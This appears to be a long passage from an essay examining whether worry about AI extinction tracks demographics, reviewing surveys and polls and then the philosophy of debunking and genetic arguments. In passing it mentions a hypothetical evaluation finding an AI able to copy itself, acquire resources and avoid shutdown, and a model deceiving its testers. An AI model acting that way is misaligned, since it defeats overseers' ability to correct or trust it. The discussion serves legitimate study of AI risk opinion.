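Being optimistic about AI in general is also different from thinking extinction unlikely. A researcher may expect AI to cure diseases and raise incomes, yet believe that it has a 10% chance of killing everyone, while another may expect more surveillance and discrimination but consider extinction far-fetched. In the AI Impacts survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

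The closest Pew came to asking about extinction was a question on whether AI will cause major harm to humans in the next 20 years, though "major harm" could mean something far less serious. One in five experts thought such harm extremely or very likely, but McClain and colleagues do not give separate figures for men and women.

Pew's results therefore don't settle whether the correlation claim holds for worry about extinction, but they make it harder to believe. Critics would have to argue that women in AI are more pessimistic than men about the technology in general but less afraid that it will kill everyone. That is possible, and many writers on AI ethics hold such views, but critics would need separate evidence that it is true of women in AI.

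The survey can't test the "white" part of the theory. Half of the experts were Asian and 32% were White, but only 5% were Hispanic and 2% Black. Pew considered the last two groups too small to analyse and published no comparison by race.

### Familiarity with safety research

Some researchers may worry less because they know less about the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this idea in a survey of 111 AI experts, about 10% of those invited. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Most of the people invited had published papers at NeurIPS.

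Field asked AI experts how well they knew four terms from AI safety. Of these experts, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the main reply to the projection argument, and 58% were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than the people checking them.

The experts who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. But 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so even among those who didn't know the terms, many took the subject seriously.

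Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a weak negative correlation (−0.23) with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, and accounted for about 5% of the variation in that belief. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, who know such terms because of their work and rarely think the risks are overstated. This group could have produced much of the correlation by itself.

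The correlation also doesn't show that learning about safety makes people worry, because worried people have more reason to read about it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried, and that 60% of the worried and 20% of the others read about safety, without any of them changing their minds. Then 43% of the readers would be worried, compared with 11% of the non-readers.

Field also ran an experiment to test whether reading about the risks makes people more concerned. Participants rated the same statements before and after reading one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three of the texts discussed the dangers of advanced technology, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell on AI with the wrong goals, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. Participants' views barely changed, and the small shifts could have been due to chance. A few minutes of reading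 therefore does not make sceptics worried, though months of study might.

In the AI Impacts survey, too, researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a higher median extinction risk (9%) than those who had thought little about them (5%). Grace and colleagues warn that concern may have led the first group to think about the subject.

That difference is about as large as the one between researchers educated in Asia and those educated in the West, so these results do not show that familiarity matters more than background. Field collected no demographic data, and neither survey reports how gender and familiarity relate to fear of extinction in the same respondents.

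### What effective altruists want to fund

The EA Survey measured both demographics and involvement. In 2022, about 3,000 respondents rated causes from 1 (no resources) to 5 (top priority). Elsey and Moss, in *EA Survey*, averaged each person's ratings for longtermist causes, including AI risk, biosecurity and nuclear security, and subtracted the person's average for "neartermist" ones, such as global poverty and mental health.

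High engagement with EA was the strongest predictor of favouring longtermist causes. Being a man, being White and being younger also predicted it. These results come from a regression, a formula fitted to the data that predicts each person's score from several traits at once. A simplified version is

score = *a* + *b*₁(man) + *b*₂(White) + *b*₃(highly engaged) + *b*₄(age).

"Man" equals 1 for men and 0 for everyone else, and "White" and "highly engaged" work the same way. The regression coefficient *b*₁ is the average difference in score between a man and someone who is not a man but has the same ethnicity, engagement and age. If *b*₁ were 0.2, the man's predicted score would be 0.2 points higher.

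A coefficient does not show that a trait causes the difference, and it can leave out indirect effects. Suppose highly engaged people score half a point higher than others, and the share who are highly engaged is ten percentage points larger among men than among everyone else. Engagement would then add 0.05 points to the gap between the two groups, and *b*₁ would not include it.

The score is the difference between two ratings, so men can get a higher score by caring more about AI or by caring less about poverty. Elsey and Moss found that men gave lower ratings to global poverty and mental health, and that White respondents gave slightly lower ratings to neartermist causes. The 2022 result is therefore weak evidence that White men worry more about AI.

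Men in the survey were also more willing to support projects with a small chance of a very large benefit, and more likely to think the long-term future matters most in doing good. People who held these views tended to give AI risk a higher priority. Two members could agree on the chance of a catastrophe and still disagree about funding, because one of them is less willing to support projects that are unlikely to succeed.

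In a 2024 survey of effective altruists, about 1,850 people rated causes and gave the highest ratings to AI risk and to global health and poverty. They were also asked to divide the movement's resources between broad groups of causes. Highly engaged members gave 38.9% to longtermist causes, and less engaged members gave 29.7%. Being a man was only marginally linked to giving these causes more, and ethnicity and age had no substantial link. Women and nonbinary members rated climate change and mental health higher than men did.

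The earlier survey measured priorities with a score and the later one with a share of resources, so the influence of gender may not have declined between them. But in both years engagement predicted priorities better than gender or ethnicity did. As with familiarity, the cause could run in either direction. People may adopt the movement's priorities as they become more involved, or people who already share them may be more likely to stay and become more involved.

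Even a strong link between gender and worry about AI inside the movement might not exist outside it, because everyone who answered had chosen to join. Suppose a population has 100,000 men and 100,000 women, and 20% of each group worry about AI. If 1% of the worried men join, perhaps because they hear about EA in computer science departments, but only 0.5% of the worried women do, the movement gains 200 worried men and 100 worried women. If 0.25% of everyone else joins, it also gains 200 men and 200 women who aren't worried. Half of the male members would then be worried, compared with a third of the female members, even though men and women in the population are equally likely to worry.

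### When worried and sceptical forecasters argue

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI. It brought together 22 people, who spent weeks discussing the arguments and making forecasts. The participants who were very worried about AI were all experts on the subject, while most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

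Neither group moved substantially towards the other during the discussion. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the most promising was a finding by independent evaluators that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Sceptics would become more worried if evaluators found this, and worried participants would become less worried if they did not. But the participants expected the result to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

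The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. The worried group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave a 30% chance. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage and whether the damage would amount to an existential catastrophe.

The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the exchange cannot show how common either view is, and 22 people are too few to compare men with women. The exchange does count against the idea that people are sceptical only because they don't know the arguments. The sceptics spent weeks discussing the arguments with people who found them convincing, and their estimate was still more than 150 times lower.

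## Polls and experiments with the public: who is worried outside the field

Polls of the general public largely avoid the selection effects found in surveys of AI researchers and effective altruists, because hardly any respondents belong to either group. In 2024, Rethink Priorities' *Pulse* survey of 4,890 American adults estimated that only 1% to 2% had even a rough idea of what effective altruism is.

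Most polls, however, ask about AI in general, while the claim that concern correlates with demographics is about extinction and loss of control. Far fewer polls break down answers about those dangers by gender or race.

### Unease about AI in general

In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. Of these, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. When Pew first asked the question in 2021, 37% were more concerned than excited.

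In a larger survey in February, Pew asked 5,119 adults what impact AI would have on society over the next 20 years (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

| Group | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 22% | 36% |
| Women | 11% | 43% |
| White | 15% | 43% |
| Hispanic | 18% | 36% |
| Black | 15% | 35% |
| Asian (English speakers only) | 30% | 24% |
| Lower income | 14% | 40% |
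| Upper income | 23% | 33% |

Women are more pessimistic about AI than men, as was also true among the experts Pew surveyed in 2024. Women are also more likely to think AI is advancing too quickly (68%, compared with 58% of men). Lack of experience with AI does not explain this difference well. In 2024 men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots, but by 2026 the shares were almost equal (50% and 47%), although more men use them every day.

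White adults are the most negative of the four racial and ethnic groups, partly because only 12% of them were unsure, compared with 18% of Black and Hispanic adults. Among those who gave an opinion, about 49% of White, 44% of Hispanic and 43% of Black adults expected a negative impact. Asian adults differ much more from the other groups, and Gottfried and colleagues found that they remained more optimistic after accounting for gender, age, income and education.

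YouGov (2026) found similar patterns in a poll of 1,099 adult citizens that spring. Half of the women and 40% of the men expected AI's effects on society to be negative, as did 48% of White, 39% of Hispanic and 30% of Black respondents. Among people with a college degree, 42% expected positive effects and 40% expected negative ones, while among people without a degree, 25% expected positive effects and 48% expected negative ones. General unease about AI was therefore more common in these two polls among people with less education or income.

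The wording of a question can make the gap between men and women almost disappear. In 2025 Gallup's *AI* asked Americans to choose between two descriptions of AI. Half chose "just the latest in a long line of technological advancements", and half chose a description of it as something very different that threatens to harm humans and society. Answers varied little by gender or age but a great deal by how often people used AI. 71% of people who used generative AI every day considered it just another advance, compared with 35% of those who never used it. This may be because using AI reassures people, or because people who fear it avoid using it.

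Opinion has since become more negative, especially among the young. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of people who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and reached 47% among adults under 30.

Americans are also more concerned about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked the same question (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). In that 2025 survey, about half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% in South Korea. This fits the idea that fear of AI is Western, but only for general unease. AI researchers educated in Asia gave a higher chance of extinction than those educated in the West, and were also more hopeful.

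### Women, perceived risk and the use of AI in Britain

Worry may affect who gets involved with AI. Stephany and Duszynski (2026), in *Women Worry, Men Adopt?*, looked for a link between worry and use in two waves of a British government survey, with 4,225 respondents in 2023 and 4,947 in 2024. They found that 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women were frequent users, meaning they used generative AI for personal purposes at least once a week.

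The gap between men and women in frequent AI use was about 17 points among people who thought AI endangered mental health, and about nine among those worried about its effect on the environment. It was under five among people who were optimistic about AI's effect on society. Worried men often still used AI frequently, and were much more likely to do so than worried women.

Stephany and Duszynski then built a risk index from four yes-or-no answers, on mental health, the climate, data privacy and jobs. The average score was about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than one risk per respondent. They trained separate models for men and women in three age groups to predict who was a frequent user, using this index, education, occupation and digital skills. Among people aged 18 to 35, the index was the second most useful predictor for women and the fifth for men. Among those aged 36 to 50, it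 was the most useful for both.

The predictions were only modestly accurate. If one frequent user and one other person were picked at random, the models would score the frequent user higher 61% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study's most striking result, a gap of nearly 46 points among people who understood AI well and worried about mental health, comes from a small subgroup. If that subgroup contained 30 men and 30 women, the gap's margin of error would be more than 20 points.

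The team also matched people in the 2023 wave with similar people in the 2024 wave. Young women who were more optimistic about AI's effect on society than their 2023 counterparts were also more likely to use it (34% compared with 14%). The increase for young men, from 22% to 38%, was not statistically significant. The two waves contain different people, so the study did not observe individual women becoming more optimistic and then starting to use AI. Stephany and Duszynski do not treat the result as proof of cause and effect.

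If worry keeps women away from AI, it could help explain why the field is mostly male. Women who dislike where the technology is going would be less likely to try it, study it or take a job in it, and surveys of researchers would understate how worried women in general are. The study does not show whether this applies to fear of extinction, which its index does not include.

### Worry about extinction

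YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth". In 2023, YouGov found that 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June (YouGov, 2025), and 45% in spring 2026. Fear of extinction was therefore about as common in 2026 as in 2023, although general unease about AI has grown over a longer period.

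People who have worked in technology seem about as concerned as the general public. In early 2026 YouGov asked 2,177 adults whether they were concerned that any technology, including AI, would end the human race. Of all respondents, 41% were concerned, compared with 43% of those who had ever worked in technology.

The most useful poll for comparing men and women is one that YouGov (2025) conducted in August 2025 with 1,128 adult citizens. Respondents picked up to three likely causes of human extinction from a list that included AI, nuclear war, climate change and asteroids. They also said how they felt about AI in general, so we can compare both answers from the same sample.

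| Group | Feel negative about AI | Chose AI as a likely cause of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 35% | 16% |
| Women | 43% | 17% |
| White | 42% | 16% |
| Black | 25% | 17% |
| Hispanic | 34% | 20% |
| Family income under $50,000 | 36% | 15% |
| Family income of $100,000 or more | 46% | 21% |

Men and women differ by eight points in the first column and by one point in the second, on extinction. Allowing for sample size and weighting, the true difference on extinction could range from about five points more among men to seven points more among women. The share of men who are worried could therefore be slightly higher than the share of women, but it is very unlikely to be much higher. White and Black respondents also gave almost the same answer on extinction, despite a large difference in how they felt about AI.

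Income is the only trait for which the second column shows a difference in the direction critics would expect. The richest group chose AI more often than the poorest, but the six-point difference is within the margin of error. The question is also limited because it measures how AI ranks among other dangers, so a person who considers every kind of extinction very unlikely can still choose AI.

A 2024 Rethink Priorities survey asked about a danger closer to loss of control. It included a statement that advanced AI could become a significant danger to humanity, one that would require research, regulation or even a pause in development. Women agreed with this statement more than men did. They also agreed more with a second statement that prioritized problems such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy over more speculative harms. Rethink Priorities' early 2025 survey of about 2,800 people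 found the same gender difference on such statements.

The results for race are less clear. In 2024, people of all racial groups agreed about equally with the statement on bias and privacy, but only White adults reliably agreed more with the one on danger to humanity. This slightly supports the view that White people put more weight on distant risks relative to present ones. However, the survey had fewer respondents from each of the other groups, which made a difference harder to establish for them. The 2025 survey cannot settle the matter, because Rethink Priorities reported that White adults were more worried about AI in its summary but that non-white adults were more worried in the main text.

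Few people act on these fears. In *The Argument*'s poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Since 25% of all voters expected extinction without naming AI, about 2% did both. So voters who expected extinction were hardly more likely to name AI (around 7%) than voters as a whole (6%). Polls therefore measure who agrees that the danger exists, but are a much weaker guide to who will change careers because of it.

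### How a worried group can be mostly male

A mostly male field can produce a mostly male group of safety advocates even if the women in it worry more than the men.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 250 are women. If 40% of the women and 30% of the men are worried about AI, there are 100 worried women and 225 worried men. The worried group is then 69% male, compared with 75% for the whole field. An outsider who looked only at the worried group might wrongly conclude that men are more likely to worry.

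In general, let *f* be the share of women in the field, *w* the share of women who are worried and *m* the share of men who are worried. Women's share of the worried group is

*fw* / (*fw* + (1 − *f*)*m*).

If women make up a quarter of the field, they would have to be three times as likely as men to worry for half of the worried group to be women. For example, if 30% of the men were worried, 90% of the women would have to be.

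The same formula can show when a group has more men than the field's gender mix alone would explain. In AE Studio's survey, about 10% of alignment researchers were women. To produce that share from a field with 25% women, women would have to be a third as likely as men to worry and join. No poll of the public shows nearly so large a gender difference in worry about extinction. Unless women in AI research are very unlike other women, narrow recruitment or the survey's reliance on LessWrong is a more likely explanation.

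### The white male effect

Research on other dangers suggests that white men may be the least worried group. In *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (1994), James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz surveyed 1,512 Americans about 25 hazards, such as nuclear waste, pesticides and smoking. White men tended to rate the hazards as less serious than white women, non-white men and non-white women did, and these three groups gave fairly similar ratings. Later American studies found the same pattern, now known as the white male effect, for many hazards.

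Most white men, however, rated the risks much as other respondents did. The effect came largely from about 30% of white men, who rated the risks as extremely low. These men were better educated, richer, more conservative and more trusting of experts and institutions than other respondents. If 30% of white men rate a hazard at 1 and everyone else rates it at 3, white men average 2.4, even though most of them agree with everyone else.

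Researchers have proposed several explanations. One is that men know more about science and are less easily alarmed. But Richard Barke, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Slovic found in 1997 that female physical scientists saw more risk in nuclear technology than their male colleagues. Another is that biology or upbringing makes women more protective of health and safety. Neither explains why non-white men gave higher risk ratings than white men.

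Flynn and colleagues suggested that power affects how people see risk. White men are more likely to run, own or profit from hazardous industries and less likely to live beside a waste dump. There is some evidence for this from Sweden, where men and women are more equal than in the United States. Anna Olofsson and Saman Rashid reported in 2011 that men and women there saw similar levels of risk, while people with a foreign background saw more.

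Dan Kahan and colleagues offered a different account in *Culture and Identity-Protective Cognition* (2007). They surveyed 1,800 Americans and found that the effect was concentrated among white men who favoured social hierarchy and individual freedom from regulation. They argued that people dismiss a risk when taking it seriously would threaten their own status or way of life. For example, a man who takes pride in owning guns or running a factory has a reason to doubt that guns or factories are dangerous.

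Critics of AI safety could use this account. If people fear whatever threatens their status, men who are proud of their intelligence might fear a more intelligent machine, as Cave predicts. The white male effect would then be reversed for AI, with white men more worried than other people. The power explanation instead predicts that the men who build and own AI will be the least worried about it.

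Neither pattern fits the polls well. On general unease, women are more negative than men, as expected, but White adults are more negative than the other racial groups, contrary to expectation. None of the polls above gives separate figures for White men. If the seven-point gap between men and women in Pew's survey is the same in every racial group, about 39% or 40% of White men would expect AI to have a negative effect on society, roughly the same as Black women and more than Black men (about 31% or 32%). On extinction, the YouGov poll shows hardly any difference by gender or between Black and White adults, so it supports neither the usual effect nor its reverse.

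These averages could still hide an unusual minority, as averages did in 1994. A poll of 1,100 American adults includes perhaps 330 white men. If they are typical of the public, only three to seven of them would have heard of effective altruism, and those few could all be terrified of AI without changing the result. The polls are good evidence that white men in general are not more afraid of AI than other people, but they cannot show why a few thousand people made AI safety their career.

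### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

A common form of the privilege argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 people in total, they randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about AI that warned of catastrophe, described present harms such as bias, or described benefits. Participants then rated their concern about various risks.

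Reading warnings of catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. They were much more worried about present harms than about extinction, whatever they had read.

Rethink Priorities' surveys support this finding. In 2024, people who agreed that AI could endanger humanity also tended to agree that bias and privacy deserve more attention than speculative harms (correlation 0.49). In 2025, some respondents rated a version that expressed concern about bias and privacy without comparing them to speculative harms. Average agreement, on a scale from −3 to 3, was 1.4 for this version and 1.0 for the version with the comparison. Most of the public seems to see no conflict between the two kinds of worry.

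The experiments do not refute the agenda version of the argument, which is about how editors and funders divide limited space and money. Hoes and Gilardi measured what individuals felt shortly after reading a few headlines.

Extinction may also be a poor subject for a campaign. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. If existential risk appealed especially to one kind of person, such as white men, those messages should have done relatively well among them.

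### Does it matter who gives the warning?

In polls, women agree with warnings about AI at least as much as men do, so there is no sign that women take AI safety less seriously because most of its best-known advocates are men. But the polls can't rule this out, because women might be even more worried if they heard the same warnings from other women. To find out, researchers would have to give people identical warnings and randomly vary the messenger.

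Experiments on other subjects suggest that a messenger's apparent values can matter a great deal. In *Who Fears the HPV Vaccine, Who Doesn't, and Why?*, Kahan and colleagues (2010) showed more than 1,500 Americans arguments for and against requiring the vaccine for schoolgirls, attributed to invented experts whose appearance and publications hinted at their politics. Participants disagreed with one another more when the expert who seemed to share their values argued for the side they would normally favor, and less when that expert argued for the other side.

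A speaker's race can matter too, at least in person. In *Does Diversity Matter for Health?*, Marcella Alsan, Owen Garrick and Grant Graziani (2019) randomly assigned Black men at a clinic in Oakland, California, to Black or non-Black doctors. When the men had seen only the doctor's photograph, the doctor's race made no difference to which preventive tests they wanted. After they had met, those with a Black doctor agreed to more tests. A conversation about one's own health is very different from a headline about AI, so the size of this effect is little guide to whom AI safety groups should choose to speak on television.

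If similar effects exist for AI, choosing a wider range of advocates could change who listens, but that change would not show that earlier listeners were wrong to believe or doubt the warning.

### The survey at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. Soares and Kestin surveyed the audience before and after the event and published the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

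One question asked whether people agreed with the 2023 statement, signed by Hinton and Bengio, that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, an increase of two or three of the 89 people. It could hardly have risen much further, because only about six people had not agreed at the start. People who are unconvinced of the danger seldom attend a talk with that title.

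Estimates of the probability of a catastrophe had more room to change. The median rose from about 50% to about 70%, and the mean rose by about six percentage points. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

These changes are weak evidence that such talks persuade people. No comparison group attended a different lecture, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Newcomers who chose to attend may also be more open to the argument than those who stayed at home. Field's experiment, which assigned texts at random, found hardly any change among AI experts.

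The survey recorded people's occupations but not their gender or race, so it can't show whether Soares was more convincing to men. Its comparison figures are more relevant to the charge that this is an elite fear. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70% agreed with the same statement. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024, only about 40% did.

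## Philosophical argument: what a belief's origin says about its truth

The polls give little support to the idea that white men are especially afraid of AI, but a critic could still argue that the fear's origin discredits it. The critic could trace the fear to something narrower than gender, such as a few web forums, or a future poll might find a gap between men and women after all. Either way, the critic would have to explain why the cause of a belief is a reason to doubt it.

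Sometimes the cause of a belief is also the best reason for holding it. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes a friend's new baby is a boy because they remember that his name is Owen. The memory both causes the belief and justifies it. A researcher who worries about AI because she watched a model deceive its testers is in a similar position, but someone who worries because he saw *The Terminator* as a child is not.

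In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, Srinivasan (2019) uses the term "genealogical anxiety" for the fear that the origins of our beliefs will turn out to undermine them. Critics have long tried to provoke this anxiety. The ancient Greek philosopher Xenophanes remarked that if horses and cattle could paint, they would give their gods the bodies of horses and cattle. Srinivasan points out that this remark is compatible with the existence of gods who do look human. The argument that domineering men imagine domineering machines has the same form.

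### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of concluding that a belief is true or false merely because of where it came from. Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel introduced the term in a 1934 book on logic. Around the same time, Hans Reichenbach distinguished between how people discover a theory and how they justify it. According to Srinivasan, Reichenbach apparently wanted to answer the Nazis, who condemned theories of "Jewish origin", including his own.

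The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives another example from the same period in *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021). German scientists were among the first to establish that smoking causes cancer, and Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public places. When other countries considered bans, the tobacco industry reminded people of this history. This was a bad argument because the evidence that smoking kills does not depend on what the Nazis thought.

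But Boudry mainly argues that few beliefs have such strong evidence behind them. If a friend says that the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then learn that he suffers from delusions of persecution, you will stop taking the story seriously. The CIA could still be listening, but your only evidence was your friend's word. Boudry concludes that we can ignore a belief's origin only when we have solid independent grounds for the belief.

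The risk from AI lies between these two cases. People can assess the argument from instrumental convergence without knowing who invented it, and they can test AI systems. But nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, and well-informed forecasters disagree widely about how likely one is. Most of the public can't check the technical work themselves. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, notes that we learn most of what we believe from other people, and often reject what they tell us on the grounds that they are biased. Someone who has to decide whom to trust can reasonably ask whether AI safety advocates are biased.

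Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, distinguishes unreliable ways of forming beliefs from "anti-reliable" ones, which are wrong more often than right. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is unreliable but still right about half the time. Learning that someone got a belief from an eight-ball therefore removes a reason to accept it without providing a reason to think it false. An anti-reliable source, such as a teenager determined to disagree with their parents about everything, would provide that reason, but Klement thinks such sources are rare. Proof that all fear of AI came from films would show that the fear is a poor guide, but not that AI is safe.

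Origins matter more when an argument relies on them. Someone might say that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio know more about AI than almost anyone, and that the best explanation for their alarm is that the danger is real. Klement regards arguments like this as legitimate, but it is equally legitimate to reply with a better explanation. If a critic could show that Hinton and Bengio were alarmed for reasons unrelated to AI, this argument would fail, but other arguments for the same conclusion, such as instrumental convergence, would be unaffected.

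### The steps of a debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to show that people should give up a belief because of what caused it. *When and Why People Deem Explanations “Debunking”* describes its usual form, drawing on Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011). The argument has three steps:

1. A particular cause explains why people hold the belief.
2. That cause does not track the truth, meaning that it would have produced the belief whether or not the belief was true.
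3. People who learn this about a belief should abandon it.

Suppose you are convinced that sunlight is extremely dangerous, and then learn that you have a virus that makes everyone who catches it believe this. You no longer have a good reason for your belief, although sunlight may still be dangerous.

An argument of this kind about AI might start from Cave's theory that elite men fear intelligent machines because their status depends on their intelligence. The next premise would be that these men would feel this fear even if the machines were harmless, and the conclusion would be that they should stop believing the machines are dangerous.

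The cause in the first step has to explain most of the belief. A woman who dislikes her neighbour might report him for breaking into a car. Her dislike may explain why she was watching him and why she called the police so quickly, but it doesn't undermine her report if she saw him smash the window. Similarly, fear of losing status could explain why a programmer started reading about AI risk, while the arguments explain why he is still worried.

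The second step is hard to reconcile with people who change their minds. When Hinton left Google in 2023, he said he had once thought that AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He was white, male and eminent both before and after the change, so these traits alone can't explain it. A critic could answer that progress in AI triggered a latent fear of losing status. But that fear would then be a response to how capable the machines are, which is part of what makes them dangerous, though not to whether they have harmful goals, which is the other part.

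Philosophers disagree about the third step. Silva (2018), in *Etiological information and diminishing justification*, argues that information about a belief's origin can by itself make the belief less justified, for example when a believer in God learns that her faith is due to her upbringing. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which such information is worrying but doesn't justify giving up the belief. The information can still give people a reason to act. A safety organisation that suspected its staff of thinking too much alike could pay sceptics to attack its main arguments, without first lowering its estimate of the risk.

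Srinivasan doubts that debunking arguments can show that someone lacks knowledge. The most promising ones rely on the principle that a belief is not knowledge if the method that produced it could easily have produced a false belief. But people describe the method differently depending on whether they accept the belief. Srinivasan imagines a critic who dismisses her feminism as the product of a left-wing education. The critic thinks she believes what she was taught, while she thinks she formed her beliefs by reflecting on women's experiences with the help of feminist theory. Nobody can decide between these descriptions without taking a view on whether feminism is right.

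The same thing happens with AI. A critic says a safety researcher believes whatever people on LessWrong believe, and the researcher says she believes what the arguments and experiments support. To find out who is right, we would have to evaluate the arguments and experiments, which the debunking argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

### When an influence is evidence of error

Nearly everyone's beliefs depend partly on accidents of upbringing and education. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school. He later realised that people of his generation who had studied philosophy at Oxford tended to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements true by definition from those true because of facts about the world. Those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it, although both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen found this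 disturbing, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) defines an irrelevant influence as a factor that has affected someone's belief but has no bearing on whether the belief is true. If all such influences undermined beliefs, we would have to give up most of what we think, but if none did, learning that someone had brainwashed us would be no reason to change our minds. Vavova tries to work out which of these influences should make us doubt our beliefs.

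In one of her examples, you take part in an experiment. You watch a short video, read some data on pet therapy for chronically ill old people, and leave convinced that it works. The experimenters then tell you that they hid cues in the video shown to half of the participants, to make them read the data this way, but won't say which half. There is now a 50% chance that the cues influenced you, so you should be less confident. You can't answer that pet therapy works and that you must therefore have been in the other half, because that assumes what is in doubt.

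The experimenters' message matters because it makes an error probable, not merely possible. It is always possible that someone has manipulated you or that you are a brain in a vat. Vavova therefore proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. An independent reason can't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it. She rejects the stricter rule that people must revise a belief unless they can independently prove their own reliability, because it would require them to revise almost all their beliefs.

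On this view, telling a man that he is worried about AI only because he is a man raises the possibility that his worry is mistaken, but doesn't make it probable. For that, a critic would need something like the experimenters' message, such as evidence that men overestimate dangers of this kind. If anything, the white male effect found for other hazards suggests that white men in AI research may not be worried enough.

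A critic who points to community instead of gender has a better case. A student might join an effective altruism group, come to think that AI may kill everyone, and realise that if she had joined an AI ethics group instead, she would probably now call this fear a distraction. If she has no independent reason to think that either group reasons better about AI, she is in Cohen's position and should be less sure of her view. The survey evidence fits this argument better than the one about gender, because involvement in effective altruism predicted members' priorities better than being a man did.

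The student might, however, find independent grounds for trusting her group. In Vavova's example, Cohen could keep his belief if he had reason to think that Harvard's professors were more charismatic and swayed their students more. The student could compare the two groups' past predictions about AI. If her group had been better at predicting how fast AI would improve, she would have a reason to trust it on questions about capability, but a weaker reason to trust it on whether AI systems will have harmful goals.

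The student down the corridor has the same problem. If neither can find a reason to trust her own group more, both should move towards the middle. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% should lower her estimate, and someone who puts it at 0.1% should raise hers. Critics often use this argument to dismiss people who are worried about AI, but it would also make some critics more worried.

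White suspects that the problem is about disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be troubled that intelligent people with the same information think he is wrong, and the story about Oxford gives him no further reason for doubt. Vavova replies that if a dictator had brainwashed everyone, nobody would disagree, but finding out about the brainwashing would still be a reason for doubt. If White is right, the best reason for safety researchers to be less confident is that skilled forecasters heard their arguments at length and still put the risk near 0.1%, and the number of men among the researchers is irrelevant.

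### What a biased witness is worth

Probability theory can show how much an outsider should learn from a group's belief. Let *p* be the probability that the outsider gives to the risk before hearing what the group thinks. Let *a* be the chance that the group would believe in the risk if it is real, and *b* the chance that it would believe in the risk if it is not. By Bayes' theorem, the probability after hearing that the group does believe in it is

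*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*).

Suppose the outsider starts by giving the risk a 10% chance of being real, and the group would believe in it 60% of the time whether or not it is real. In 1,000 such situations, the risk would be real in 100, and the group would believe in it in 60 of those. The group would also believe in it in 540 of the 900 situations where it is not real. The risk is therefore real in 60 of the 600 situations where the group believes in it, which is still 10%. As with the patient with the virus, the outsider learns nothing from the group's belief about whether the risk is real.

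Now suppose the group is biased but still responds to evidence, so that it would believe in the risk 60% of the time when it is real and 20% of the time when it is not. It would then believe in the risk correctly in 60 situations and wrongly in 180, which raises the probability that the risk is real to 25%. A biased group can therefore still be worth listening to.

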